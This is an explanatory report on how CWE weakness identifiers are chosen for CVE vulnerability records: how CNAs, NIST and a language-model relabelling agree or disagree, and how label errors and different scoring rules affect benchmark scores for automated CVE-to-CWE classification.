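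Choosing between CWE-190 and CWE-131 is harder. Both sit directly under the pillar for incorrect calculation, so neither is a more specific version of the other. MITRE describes CWE-131 as broad and says it may be a chain or reflect a difference of perspective. Its examples include a program that reserves three bytes for three four-byte integers, and one that leaves no room for the marker at the end of a list. Neither calculation overflows, so CWE-131 fits both well. In the C example, the size is wrong because the multiplication wrapped around, which is the error CWE-190 describes. MITRE's pages for CWE-190, CWE-131 and CWE-680 all include similar code, which multiplies a number of images by the size of each. In its commentary, MITRE labels the multiplication CWE-190 and the later memory errors CWE-119, but it doesn't label any of this code CWE-131, even on the CWE-131 page.

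That leaves CWE-190 and CWE-122. Repairing either would stop the attack, so the choice depends on what else each repair fixes. If the loop stopped at the end of the reserved memory, the program would be safe but would load only one item from a file of 268,435,457, because `size` would still be wrong. If the program did the arithmetic in 64 bits on a 64-bit machine, it would request the right amount of memory and the loop would fit inside it. (The computer might refuse so large a request, and the code doesn't check for a refusal, but that is a separate mistake.) The multiplication is therefore the better candidate for the root cause. MITRE's general guidance supports this, noting that an integer overflow can be primary to a buffer overflow when it makes a program allocate less memory than expected.

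By the same logic, one could go back another step to the missing check on `count`. Whether that is right depends on the file format. If the format allows at most 10,000 items, accepting 268 million is already a mistake, and CWE-1284 is the first weakness in the chain. If the format has no limit, the number is unusual but valid, and a programmer would add a limit only because the multiplication can't handle larger values. The example has no such limit, so the best single answer is CWE-190. A record with room for a second identifier should also include CWE-122, because MITRE prefers separate labels for the weaknesses in a chain.

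An analyst who starts from the out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) can still reach this answer through the CWE's own links, but only by first going up to its parent, CWE-119. MITRE attached the "can precede" links from CWE-190 and CWE-131 to that parent.

### A missing check: authentication or authorisation

Suppose an advisory reports that a "missing check" on a company's export page lets remote attackers download customer records. The missing check could be authentication, which establishes who a user is, or authorisation, which determines what that user may do. Summers told Help Net Security that the two terms have no universally accepted definitions and that people often confuse them. The abbreviation "auth" adds to the confusion, and MITRE's *CWE-862* discourages it in favour of "AuthN" for authentication and "AuthZ" for authorisation.

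Three entries are plausible. According to GCVE's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function*, CWE-306 applies when a product performs no authentication for a function that requires a provable identity or uses a lot of resources. CWE-862 applies when a product doesn't check whether an actor may access a resource or perform an action. CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", applies when a product performs that check incorrectly.

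Two requests to the export page would narrow this down. If the page rejects a visitor who isn't logged in but lets any employee export records meant only for managers, authentication works and authorisation doesn't. The code would then show whether the authorisation check is missing or faulty. MITRE's example of a missing check is a message board that verifies a user's password and then displays whichever private message the user requests. Its example of a faulty check, on the page for CWE-863, is a medical records program that reads the user's role from a cookie, which an attacker can set to "Reader".

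If the page serves a visitor who isn't logged in, and every employee is entitled to export records, then only the login is missing and CWE-306 is correct. The choice is harder if the page serves anyone but only managers should be able to use it. Adding a login would still leave the records open to every employee, so both checks are missing. The definition of CWE-862 fits, since it refers only to "an actor", identified or not. But MITRE's explanation of authorisation under CWE-863 assumes a user with a given identity, and on that reading authorisation applies only after someone has logged in. If only one label is possible, the preference for base weaknesses favours CWE-306, which MITRE's *CWE-306* lists as an allowed base in version 4.20, over CWE-862, a class that requires review. That preference is based on the level of abstraction, though, and doesn't show which missing check matters more.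 Recording both would be more useful to whoever has to repair the page.

MITRE's own material does not always clearly separate absent checks (CWE-862) from faulty ones (CWE-863) either. Two real cases appear on both the version 5.0 page for CWE-862 and an older copy of the page for CWE-863. In one, a network management product misreads the setting for which computers may connect. CWE-863 seems the better fit because the product does check, but against the wrong list. Either weakness can also result from an earlier one. In another of MITRE's cases, a program ignores the result of a function that looks up a username (CWE-252), then uses a variable that was never given a value (CWE-457), and so gives the wrong person access (CWE-863).

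### A description that gives only an impact

Now suppose the record for the image viewer contains only the statement that a crafted image lets a remote attacker execute arbitrary code. "Remote attacker" is a prerequisite, "crafted image" is the means of attack, and "execute arbitrary code" is an impact. After setting these aside, a person has no terms left to search for.

It is hard to identify the root cause by working backwards from the impact. MITRE lists the execution of unauthorised code as a possible consequence of all five candidates for the C example, and it mentions arbitrary code execution under CWE-863 too, so the impact doesn't show whether the bug involves memory. Calling the bug "memory corruption" would narrow the candidates somewhat, but MITRE notes that people often use this term for the consequences of an out-of-bounds write, and the original mistake would still be unknown.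 CWE-20, improper input validation, is discouraged and would add nothing to the description.

The analyst should instead follow the record's references to an advisory, a bug report or a patch. A patch that widens `size` to 64 bits would suggest that the root cause is the multiplication. A patch that only adds a bounds check to the loop would suggest that it is the write, though the developer might have fixed the symptom instead. If there are no useful references, the analyst should then ask the CNA or the vendor. Summers considers labels from CNAs generally more valuable because CNAs know the vulnerability and have access to the product.

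If nobody can supply the missing detail, the analyst should leave out the CWE identifier, because people who later count the labels or train a model on them couldn't tell a guess from a finding.

### Four sources of difficulty

These cases are difficult because information is missing, several causes occur in sequence, definitions overlap, or the analyst must choose a level of abstraction. One way to separate missing information from the other difficulties is to imagine two analysts who both have the complete source code, the patch and an explanation from the developer. If they would then agree, they lacked only evidence; otherwise, they need a convention for choosing between entries.

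More evidence can, in principle, settle disagreements that come from missing information. The Excellium advisory made it possible to replace a pillar with a much more specific entry. But the evidence may not be public. According to a 2024 record in GCVE's copy, a flaw in the design program Ashlar-Vellum Cobalt comes from inadequate checks of the user's data, which can make the program write beyond a buffer. The record is labeled CWE-787, but its description fits both a skipped length check and a miscalculated size. MITRE similarly complains that public reports rarely contain enough detail to provide good examples of CWE-131.

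When a bug has several causes in sequence, evidence can establish their order but not which one to label. Careful readers of the C example will all find the same multiplication and the same write, but which matters more depends on what the label is for. Under MITRE's convention, each weakness gets its own label, which avoids the choice. Anyone who needs exactly one label per bug has to adopt a further rule, such as labelling the earliest mistake. People using that rule must still agree on how far back to look, as the missing check on `count` shows.

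More evidence helps least when definitions overlap. The export page that lacks both a login and a permission check remains ambiguous however much one knows about its code, and so does the 256-byte buffer that fits both CWE-120 and CWE-122. MITRE could resolve such cases by rewriting the definitions. Until it does, an organisation can only pick one entry and use it consistently. Some apparent overlaps are only differences in vocabulary. Summers gives "memory leak" as a phrase with several meanings, and asking the writer which one they meant would settle the confusion.

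The choice of level depends partly on evidence, which limits how specific the label can be, and partly on convention. Someone who knows that a program wrote outside a buffer, but not whether the buffer was on the heap or the stack, has no basis for going below CWE-787. Within that limit, the choice depends on the list and the purpose. The record for the stack-based over-read was labeled CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, the parent of CWE-126. MITRE called this imprecise but close enough, and noted that an analyst using View-1003 would have had to choose CWE-125 because CWE-126 isn't in that view. An analyst using the full list would choose CWE-126, and more evidence about the bug wouldn't resolve the difference.

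## Who assigns the existing labels, and how often they agree

Several organisations can label the same published vulnerability, so comparing their labels shows how often experienced labellers disagree. In a test of an AI model, such a disagreement can look like the model's mistake.

### Where a record's labels come from

The first label usually comes from the CNA that assigned the CVE number. A CVE record has one section for that CNA and separate sections for other publishers, and the record format requires a problem type only in the CNA's section. The latest CVE Program rules, in force since 25 August 2026, add an exception for a CNA that cannot determine the type or cause when it publishes. It may say so, but it must supply one when it has enough information. A CNA that knows only a vulnerability's impact can therefore leave out the CWE identifier without breaking the rules.

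Jerry Gamblin, a Cisco engineer who runs a public scorecard of CNAs, found that over 85 per cent of them provide CWE data, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). The scorecard does not measure whether that data is correct. At the same workshop, MITRE staff complained that CNAs often chose entries that were too general.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a CNA for some vulnerabilities. It also adds data to other CNAs' records through a project called Vulnrichment, and this data can include a CWE identifier.

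The third source is the NVD. Its *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* explains that one analyst reads the CVE description and the public references, then picks the most specific suitable entry in View-1003. A second, usually more experienced, analyst checks the result. If there is too little public information, they can enter the placeholder "NVD-CWE-noinfo" instead. They can also enter "NVD-CWE-Other". NVD analysts normally see less of the product than the vendor's own staff do, and they choose from a much shorter list.

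Since November 2019, the NVD has displayed the CNA's identifier next to its own. Anyone building a data set from the NVD must therefore choose one of them as the reference label, and the phrase "NVD labels" on its own in a paper may refer to either.

### What changed in April 2026

When NIST stopped trying to analyse every record, it prioritised vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software (Sivesind, 2026, *The NVD Course Correction*). NIST also moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and may analyse some of them as resources allow.

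The number of records has continued to grow. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If NIST analysed as many records in 2026 as in 2025, its most productive year, it would cover about two in five. For most of the others, the CNA's label will be the only one unless CISA adds another.

NIST also used to re-analyse every record modified after its analysts had finished. It now does so only if it knows the change materially affects its data. So if a CNA later corrects its CWE identifier, the NVD's older one may remain beside it.

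Because of these changes, the labels from before and after April 2026 come from different mixes of people, so a model could score lower on the newer records even if the model and the bugs were much the same. Machines may also soon assign more of the labels. NIST asked for advice by 13 October 2026 on using AI in the NVD, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026).

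### How NIST measures agreement

Under its Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process, NIST compares its analysts' choices with each CNA's on the last 40 records for which the CNA supplied or updated a CWE identifier. The agreement rate is the share of NVD identifiers on those records that the CNA matched.

The scoring favours the CNA in three ways. NIST counts a match if the CNA's entry is outside View-1003 but is a more specific kind of the NVD's entry, such as CWE-122 where the NVD has CWE-787. NIST also ignores any additional identifiers from the CNA, and it leaves out records on which its own analysts entered a placeholder. However, a CNA that gives one identifier where the NVD gives two can match at most half of them.

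A CNA is rated "Reference" below 70 per cent, "Contributor" from 70 per cent and "Provider" from 95 per cent. According to NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, NIST treats a Provider's data as equal to its own analysts' and may check as few as one submission in ten, so some labels that NIST treats as its own come directly from CNAs.

In NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), VulnCheck matched 25 of the 42 NVD identifiers across 40 records, or 59.5 per cent. The page appears to list VulnCheck as a Provider despite this rate, which is possible because NIST has suspended reductions in level.

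Only 17 of the 25 matches have identical identifiers. The other eight count as matches because VulnCheck chose a more specific entry. Without those eight, agreement is 40.5 per cent. If agreement requires both organisations to give exactly the same set of identifiers, it falls to 10 of 40 records. The agreement rate for the same records is therefore 60, 40 or 25 per cent, depending on the rule.

### What the disagreements look like

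The pairs below come from VulnCheck's comparison.

| VulnCheck's choice | NVD's choice | NIST's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-122, heap overflow | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | Match |
| CWE-95, eval injection | CWE-94, code injection | Match |
| CWE-706, use of an incorrectly resolved name | CWE-863, incorrect authorisation | Mismatch |
| CWE-184, incomplete list of disallowed inputs | CWE-918, server-side request forgery | Mismatch |
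| CWE-862, missing authorisation | CWE-918, server-side request forgery | Mismatch |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | CWE-352, cross-site request forgery | Mismatch |
| CWE-1282, assumed-immutable data in writable memory | CWE-1284, improper validation of a quantity | Mismatch |

The labels in the two matches differ only in abstraction level. Most of the mismatches involve a larger difference. In the third row, both labels could be true of different steps, since a program might resolve a name to the wrong object and then grant access on that basis. NIST's stated reason for this mismatch is that a more specific CWE option was available, but CWE-863 is not a kind of CWE-706. That reason explains little, because NIST gives it for most of the other mismatches too.

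The fourth row looks like a chain, in which one weakness leads to another. Server-side request forgery means that an attacker can make a server send requests to addresses it shouldn't contact. Programmers sometimes try to prevent this with a list of forbidden addresses, and a gap in the list can let a forged request through. If that happened here, VulnCheck named the root cause and the NVD named its result. The last row may just be a typing error, since CWE-1282 is mainly a hardware weakness and its number differs from the NVD's choice by one digit.

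The scoring rules also affect which disagreements count. VulnCheck labelled one record CWE-862 where the NVD chose CWE-918, and NIST counted a mismatch. On another record, VulnCheck listed both CWEs and the NVD listed only CWE-918, and NIST counted a match. A CNA can therefore raise its match rate by listing more identifiers, since NIST doesn't penalize extra ones.

### Other CNAs, and very small samples

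The other published rates are higher. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (2026), CISA matched 20 of 23 identifiers. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, matched 38 of 41 in NVD's *CWE Statistics for Wordfence as of 03/14/2025* (2025), which NIST has since replaced with a newer comparison. Two security firms scored 100 per cent, but these scores are based on only three records in NVD's *CWE Statistics for Security Risk Advisors as of 02/11/2026* (2026) and one in NVD's *CWE Statistics for Black Lantern Security as of 02/18/2026* (2026).

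| CNA | Date | Matches | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | July 2026 | 25 of 42 | 59.5% | 44–73% |
| CISA (civilian government) | January 2026 | 20 of 23 | 87.0% | 68–95% |
| Wordfence | March 2025 | 38 of 41 | 92.7% | 81–97% |
| Security Risk Advisors | February 2026 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 44–100% |
| Black Lantern Security | February 2026 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% |

The last column gives the range of long-run rates that fit each count, calculated as a Wilson interval. A perfect score on one record is compatible with almost any rate. For its single match, Black Lantern Security chose CWE-321, a hard-coded cryptographic key, while the NVD chose the more general CWE-798.

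Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the records are independent. Five of CISA's matches are for improper authentication (CWE-287), on records from 2023 with nearly consecutive numbers. If these records describe related flaws in similar products, they amount to fewer than five independent tests. Matching labels can also be imprecise, since CWE-287 is a class and both organisations may have stopped at that general entry.

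A CNA's rate depends on how hard its bugs are to classify as well as on its skill, so the gap between VulnCheck and Wordfence doesn't show that Wordfence labels more carefully. Four of the first nine records in Wordfence's comparison are for cross-site scripting, which descriptions usually name outright. VulnCheck's records include more unusual weaknesses, such as two programs interpreting the same input differently.

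NIST's comparisons also aren't a proper study of agreement between annotators, in which two trained people would label the same documents from the same list of entries without seeing each other's answers. The CNA may know the source code, while the NVD's analysts read public reports, and the two choose from different lists. NIST doesn't mention hiding the CNA's identifier from its analysts. If they see it first, it may influence them and raise the agreement rate.

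The rates give a rough lower limit on errors if each NVD identifier has only one correct counterpart, because at least one labeller must then be wrong whenever two disagree. VulnCheck and the NVD disagreed on 40.5 per cent of the identifiers, so their average error rate would be at least 20 per cent. The same calculation gives about 4 per cent for Wordfence. Where both labels are defensible, as in the chain above, neither is an error, but a test that accepts only one will still count the other as wrong.

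### Relabelling the database with a language model

A much larger comparison uses a model as the second labeller. To get cleaner labels for training a small classifier, Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 318,979 CVE descriptions with one of 205 weaknesses each. This cost about $395, or roughly an eighth of a cent per record.

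Of these records, 244,866 already had a label in the NVD. Sonnet's label matched it exactly in 73.1 per cent of cases. When Mosievskiy also accepted a parent or child of the NVD's label, agreement rose to 84.5 per cent. About two in five disagreements were therefore a single step up or down the hierarchy, such as between CWE-787 and CWE-122. The rest included wider gaps on the same branch, such as when the NVD had CWE-119 and Sonnet chose CWE-121.

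Both figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be correct. Sonnet's only input was the description, and it could not match an NVD label outside its 205 options. Its training data may also have included many of these records with their labels, which would raise agreement. The NVD's labels are uncertain too. Mosievskiy attributes them to CNAs of varying quality, although NVD analysts chose many of them.

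To find out which labels were better, Mosievskiy reviewed a random sample of 100 disagreements:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sonnet clearly more accurate | 72 |
| NVD clearly more accurate | 3 |
| Both acceptable | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 9 |

In two of the three cases where the NVD's label was better than Sonnet's, the right answer wasn't among Sonnet's options. The NVD also made clear mistakes, such as labelling a cross-site request forgery as cross-site scripting. It often used broad entries such as CWE-20, and it also used CWE-264 and CWE-399, which are only groupings of weaknesses.

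The result is suggestive, but only one person reviewed the labels, and by Mosievskiy's own account that person was not a specialist. The reviewer saw which label was Sonnet's and read Sonnet's reasoning, but the NVD's label came with no reasoning. A fairer review would hide the source of each label and use several people who know the CWE well.

At least 14 or so of Sonnet's 72 wins were probably also for precision, meaning that it picked a more specific or more general entry on the same branch as the NVD's label. If about 42% of disagreements were between parent and child entries, a sample of 100 should contain about 42 of them, and only 28 cases went to a verdict other than Sonnet's. In these parent-child cases, the NVD's label may still describe the bug correctly, and it may be the most specific one that View-1003 allows.

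The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Mosievskiy drew the sample from 74,677 disagreements, which would be 30.5 per cent of 244,866 records. But the reported match rate of 73.1 per cent implies that 26.9 per cent disagree, or about 65,900 records. The difference of nearly 9,000 is too large to be due to rounding, so it is somewhat unclear which records the sample represents.

With those reservations, the review gives another estimate of how many labels are faulty. Sonnet's label differed from the NVD's on 26.9 per cent of records. If Sonnet's was better in 72 per cent of those cases, about 19 per cent of the NVD's labels were either wrong or less precise than they could have been. This estimate leaves out any record on which Sonnet and the NVD made the same mistake.

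### Records that bundle several vulnerabilities

A label can also be hard to interpret because its record covers more than one vulnerability. The CVE Board, which governs the CVE Program, discussed this problem on 5 August 2026. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), a CNA had been grouping several vulnerabilities under one CVE number because it had more of them to process and grouping was more efficient. Board members objected that security tools need to identify each vulnerability separately. They discussed adding a note to the affected records as an interim measure.

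The practice is much older than the current surge. Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, cites a CVE number from 2006 that corresponds to 66 separate entries in another database. Jericho also found the opposite case, in which three CVE numbers from 2018 cover what appears to be one flaw in the same function of the same product.

Under the rules that took effect that August, CNAs "should" give separate vulnerabilities separate numbers. At its next recorded discussion, on 2 September, the Board planned to change "should" to "must" in the relevant provisions and to put the change to a one-week vote (*CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). It also planned penalties for CNAs that don't comply, up to removal from the programme. The Board asked for a review of known bundles, but the existing rules forbid applying a change retroactively to published records, so many of the old ones may stay as they are.

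Bundles make multiple identifiers ambiguous. A record that carries both CWE-190 and CWE-122 may describe one vulnerability, like the C example, or two unrelated bugs that the vendor fixed on the same day. It may also carry both because NVD analysts sometimes assign several identifiers when the available data is unclear. A model that answers only CWE-190 has found the root cause in the first case, missed a whole vulnerability in the second and made a reasonable choice between two guesses in the third.

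Researchers who need one reference label per record often have to drop records with several identifiers or choose one identifier for each. Dropping these records removes many chains from the test, and choosing one identifier makes the reference label arbitrary.

### What faulty labels do to a test score

A simple calculation gives the effect of label errors on a test. Let *a* be the AI model's true accuracy, the share of bugs for which it names the correct weakness. Let *e* be the share of reference labels that are wrong, and assume at first that these errors are independent of the model's. The test counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference label.

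An answer can equal the reference label in two ways. The model and the label may both be correct, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). Or both may be wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, and happen to name the same wrong weakness. If *p* is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, then:

```
measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ep
```

Take a very good model with *a* = 0.95, and let *e* and *p* both be 0.2. An error rate of 0.2 is close to the estimates from VulnCheck's comparison and from Mosievskiy's review, while the value of *p* is only an illustration. In a test of 1,000 bugs, the results would be:

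| | Reference label correct | Reference label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 760, all scored as right | 190, all scored as wrong |
| Model wrong | 40, all scored as wrong | 10, of which 2 scored as right |

The measured accuracy is 762 out of 1,000, or about 76 per cent, but 190 of the 238 answers that the test marks as wrong are correct. The model fails on one bug in twenty, although the score suggests that it fails on nearly a quarter. A perfect model would score only 80 per cent on this test.

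Label errors also make the differences between models look smaller. With the same *e* and *p*, a model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would score 68.6 per cent. The real gap of 10 points would shrink to 7.6, which could be too small to distinguish from chance in a small test.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because people probably mislabel bugs with vague descriptions most often, and models have trouble with the same bugs. If all 50 of the model's mistakes were on bugs with faulty labels, it would be right on all 800 correctly labelled bugs, and 10 of its mistakes would match the faulty labels, giving a score of 81 per cent. If none were, it would score 75 per cent. Across this range, the measured accuracy is far below the true accuracy.

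The assumption fails more seriously when a model has been trained on labels with the same faults. If labellers regularly file bugs like the C example under CWE-122 when the right answer is CWE-190, a model trained on thousands of such records can learn to make the same mistake. A test that uses labels from the same source will then count its wrong answers as correct.

If this second model is correct on 95 per cent of the bugs with correct labels but reproduces the faulty label on 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 88 per cent. Its true accuracy is at most 84 per cent, because it is wrong whenever it reproduces a faulty label. The first model has a true accuracy of 95 per cent but scored 76 per cent on the same test, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

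Only consistent errors can raise a score in this way. A model can learn that labellers prefer CWE-122 for a certain kind of description, but it can't predict when someone will mistype CWE-1284 as CWE-1282. To tell whether a model is classifying bugs correctly or repeating labellers' habits, a researcher would need a second set of labels from people who didn't help produce the training data and who worked from better evidence, such as the source code and the patch.

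## How a predicted identifier is scored

The calculation with faulty labels assumed the simplest scoring rule, exact match, under which an answer is right only if its identifier equals the reference label. If the reference label is CWE-122, heap overflow, a model scores 0 for answering CWE-787, the parent entry, and also for answering CWE-79, cross-site scripting, which is unrelated to memory. Other rules score these two answers differently, but they vary so much that the same prediction can score 0, 1 or something in between, depending on the rule.

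### Accuracy and top-3 accuracy

Accuracy under exact match is the share of records that a model labels correctly. Many models can also rank several answers, and top-3 accuracy is the share of records whose reference label is among the first three. If the reference label for the C example is CWE-190 and a model ranks CWE-122 first, CWE-787 second and CWE-190 third, the record counts as wrong under exact match but correct under top-3 accuracy.

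Top-3 accuracy suits a tool that suggests identifiers for an analyst to choose from. It is a poor measure of a program that enters one identifier in a database without review. It also hides disputes about abstraction level, because a model that answers CWE-119, CWE-787 and CWE-122 is scored correct whichever of those levels the labeller preferred.

### Common and rare weaknesses

Accuracy gives every record equal weight, so it depends mostly on the most common weaknesses. The CWE CVE Benchmark, a community project to build a shared test for this task, examined the vulnerabilities behind MITRE's Top 25 lists for 2022 and 2023. The 50 most common identifiers covered 77.6 per cent of them, while about 210 of the roughly 480 identifiers had fewer than five examples each. A model could misclassify every example of those 210 and lose little accuracy.

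Precision and recall measure performance on one weakness at a time. Precision is the share of the model's answers of, say, CWE-122 that are correct. Recall is the share of the records labelled CWE-122 that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

In a hypothetical test of 100 records, each with one label, a model labels all three integer overflows as heap overflows and all three missing authorisation checks as cross-site scripting. It labels the other 94 records correctly, including those for SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database command.

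| Weakness | Records | Model's answers | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 80 | 83 | 80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CWE-122, heap overflow | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | 3 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CWE-862, missing authorisation | 3 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

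Accuracy is 94 per cent. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the last column, is only 0.53 because the two weaknesses the model never predicts each count as much as cross-site scripting.

Micro F1 pools the counts from all the rows before calculating precision and recall. Here the model gives 94 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and it misses 6 labels, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.94. When each record has one label and the model gives one answer, micro F1 equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. A weighted average, which weights each row's F1 by its number of records, gives 0.92 and obscures the failures almost as much.

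A drawback of macro F1 is that a few records can change it substantially. If the model got just one of the integer overflows right, accuracy would rise by one point, to 95 per cent, but macro F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.65. Macro F1 also depends on which weaknesses are included in the average. Suppose the model answered CWE-20 instead of CWE-79 for one of the missing authorisation checks. Both answers are wrong, but if the average includes every identifier that the model used, CWE-20 adds another zero and macro F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.44.

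### Records with several identifiers

When a record has more than one identifier, as the record for the C example would if it listed both CWE-190 and CWE-122, exact match has to compare the model's set of identifiers with the reference set. The CWE CVE Benchmark requires two rates for this. Exact-set match is the share of records for which the two sets are identical, and at-least-one match is the share for which the model gives at least one of the reference identifiers.

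A model that answers only CWE-190 for the C example fails on exact-set match and passes on at-least-one match. Neither result shows that it found the root cause but left out the heap overflow. At-least-one match is also easy to exploit, because a model that listed all 130 or so entries of View-1003 for every record would pass on nearly all those that NVD analysts had labelled with a real weakness.

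That trick is easy to detect when precision and recall are calculated for each record, because a model that gives 130 answers has very low precision. Ordinary near misses also get sensible scores. If a model answers CWE-190, CWE-122 and CWE-787 for the C example, two of its three answers are correct and it has found both labels, so precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

Another common measure, Hamming loss, works badly on such a long list. CWE CVE Benchmark's *A Hierarchical Scoring System for Evaluating Automated CVE-to-CWE Assignments* defines it as the share of labels that a model gets wrong, counting both false and missing labels. If a record has one correct label and the model picks a different one, that makes two errors across 956 weaknesses, a loss of 0.2 per cent. A model that gave no answer would make one error and so score better.

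### What the benchmark project asks for

The plan for the CWE CVE Benchmark includes a set of records with trustworthy labels, a program that compares a tool's answers with those labels, and a public leaderboard. The project's *CVE-CWE Root Cause Mapping Dataset Requirements* requires the data to cover every weakness that CNAs and others use in practice (400 to 500, according to the project). Each weakness must have at least five records where that many exist. The records must include the text of the advisories as well as the CVE descriptions. Some records must have several identifiers, and some must be deliberately poor and flagged as such, so that researchers can see how a model behaves when it has little information. Pillars and other very general CWE entries may serve as labels only where nothing more specific exists.

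The comparison program must give full credit for the same identifier, partial credit for a related one and none for an unrelated one. It must also flag answers that have no apparent support in the description, and report results with and without the poor records.

The view determines which entries count as related and how far apart they are. View-1003 has only two levels, so entries under the same heading are at most two links apart, but in View-1000 they can be farther apart. The project chose View-1000 because its goal is to find the most specific accurate entry, which a shorter view may not contain.

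The CWE CVE Benchmark's *CWE View for Benchmarking* gives an example that is difficult to score. A record's reference labels are CWE-79 and CWE-74, and a tool answers CWE-79, CWE-89 and CWE-352. CWE-74 covers injection in general, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, a specific kind. The project asks whether the answer CWE-89 is "wrong or more right" and has considered two ways to score it.

### Scoring by distance

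The path score in the CWE CVE Benchmark's *Shortest Path* proposal depends on *d*, the number of parent or child links between two entries:

```
score = 1 / (1 + d)
```

An exact match scores 1, a parent or child 0.5, and a sibling or grandparent 0.33. The proposal sets *d* to 10 for unrelated entries, so they score 0.09, but the project requires that unrelated answers get no credit.

A more serious flaw appears when a record has several labels. The proposal averages the scores of all possible pairs, so a fully correct answer can score no higher than one that misses a label. Suppose the reference labels are CWE-79 and CWE-89, and the model predicts both. In View-1000 the path between them goes up from CWE-79 to CWE-74, then down through CWE-943 to CWE-89, so *d* is 3, which matches the project's figure. The four pairs then score 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and the average is 0.625. A model that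 predicted only CWE-79 and missed the SQL injection would score 1 and 0.25, which also averages 0.625.

Averaging over all pairs also makes precision and recall identical, since both formulas add up the same scores and divide by the same number of pairs. In the proposal's worked example, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.335. The example also places CWE-74 one link too far from both CWE-79 and CWE-89. With the distances from View-1000, all three measures would be 0.38.

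Scoring each label by its best match fixes the problem with averaging. Precision becomes the average of each predicted label's best score against the reference labels, and recall becomes the average of each reference label's best score against the predicted labels. The perfect answer now gets 1 for both. The model that answered only CWE-79 gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.625, for an F1 of 0.77.

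The CWE CVE Benchmark published a critique alongside the proposal. The critique mentions this version as one possible reading of the formula but objects to the distances. Every link counts as the same length, although a step from a pillar to a class is usually much larger than one from a base to a variant. The value of 10 for unrelated entries is arbitrary. The critique therefore recommends a different method, which the project also regards as the most promising.

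### Scoring by shared ancestors

In the CWE CVE Benchmark's *Hierarchical CWE Scoring System (HCSS)*, the comparison program first adds every ancestor of every entry to both sets. It leaves out View-1000 itself, because otherwise any two entries would have something in common. It then calculates precision and recall on the enlarged sets:

```
hierarchical precision = shared entries / entries in the enlarged prediction
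hierarchical recall    = shared entries / entries in the enlarged reference
```

Hierarchical F1 is the harmonic mean of hierarchical precision and recall. Suppose the reference label is CWE-79 and the model predicts its parent, CWE-74. Adding ancestors enlarges the reference set to CWE-79, CWE-74 and the pillar CWE-707, and the predicted set to CWE-74 and CWE-707. Precision is then 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8.

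The project's illustration can now be scored. MITRE's *Complete Weakness Hierarchy*, the version 5.0 page for View-1000, places CWE-79 directly under CWE-74 and CWE-89 under CWE-943, which is also under CWE-74. The CWE CVE Benchmark lists CWE-345 as the parent and CWE-693 as the pillar of CWE-352, cross-site request forgery.

```
Reference    79, 74         becomes   79, 74, 707                            3 entries
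Prediction   79, 89, 352    becomes   79, 74, 707, 89, 943, 352, 345, 693    8 entries
Shared                                79, 74, 707                            3 entries
```

Hierarchical precision is 3/8, or 0.375, recall is 3/3, or 1, and F1 is 0.55. The other rules give quite different results for the same prediction:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact-set match | 0 |
| At-least-one match | 1 |
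| F1 on the original sets | 0.40 |
| Path score, average of all pairs | 0.38 |
| Path score, best match per label | 0.58 |
| Hierarchical F1 | 0.55 |

The answer CWE-89 still lowers the model's hierarchical F1 to 0.67, because CWE-89 and CWE-943 add two entries that the reference doesn't have. A model that answered only CWE-79 would score 1, since CWE-74 is an ancestor of CWE-79 and is added to the prediction automatically. If the labeller had added CWE-74 for a separate injection bug in the same record, missing that bug would not lower the score.

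Entries with several parents need a further rule for which routes to the top count. A hard-coded credential (CWE-798) has three routes. The project tested how the choice affects the score on a record labelled CWE-912 and CWE-798, for which the tool answered CWE-321 and CWE-912. The F1 was 0.94 with MITRE's primary route, 0.73 with all three routes and 0.50 with one of the others. The project concluded that the choice strongly affects the score, but most of the apparent effect arises because it changed the routes only for the reference set and always gave the prediction the primary route. CWE-321, a hard-coded cryptographic key, is a child of CWE-798 and inherits all its ancestors, so the same choice of routes applies to it. If both sets follow the same rule, the three scores are 0.94, 0.96 and 0.93.

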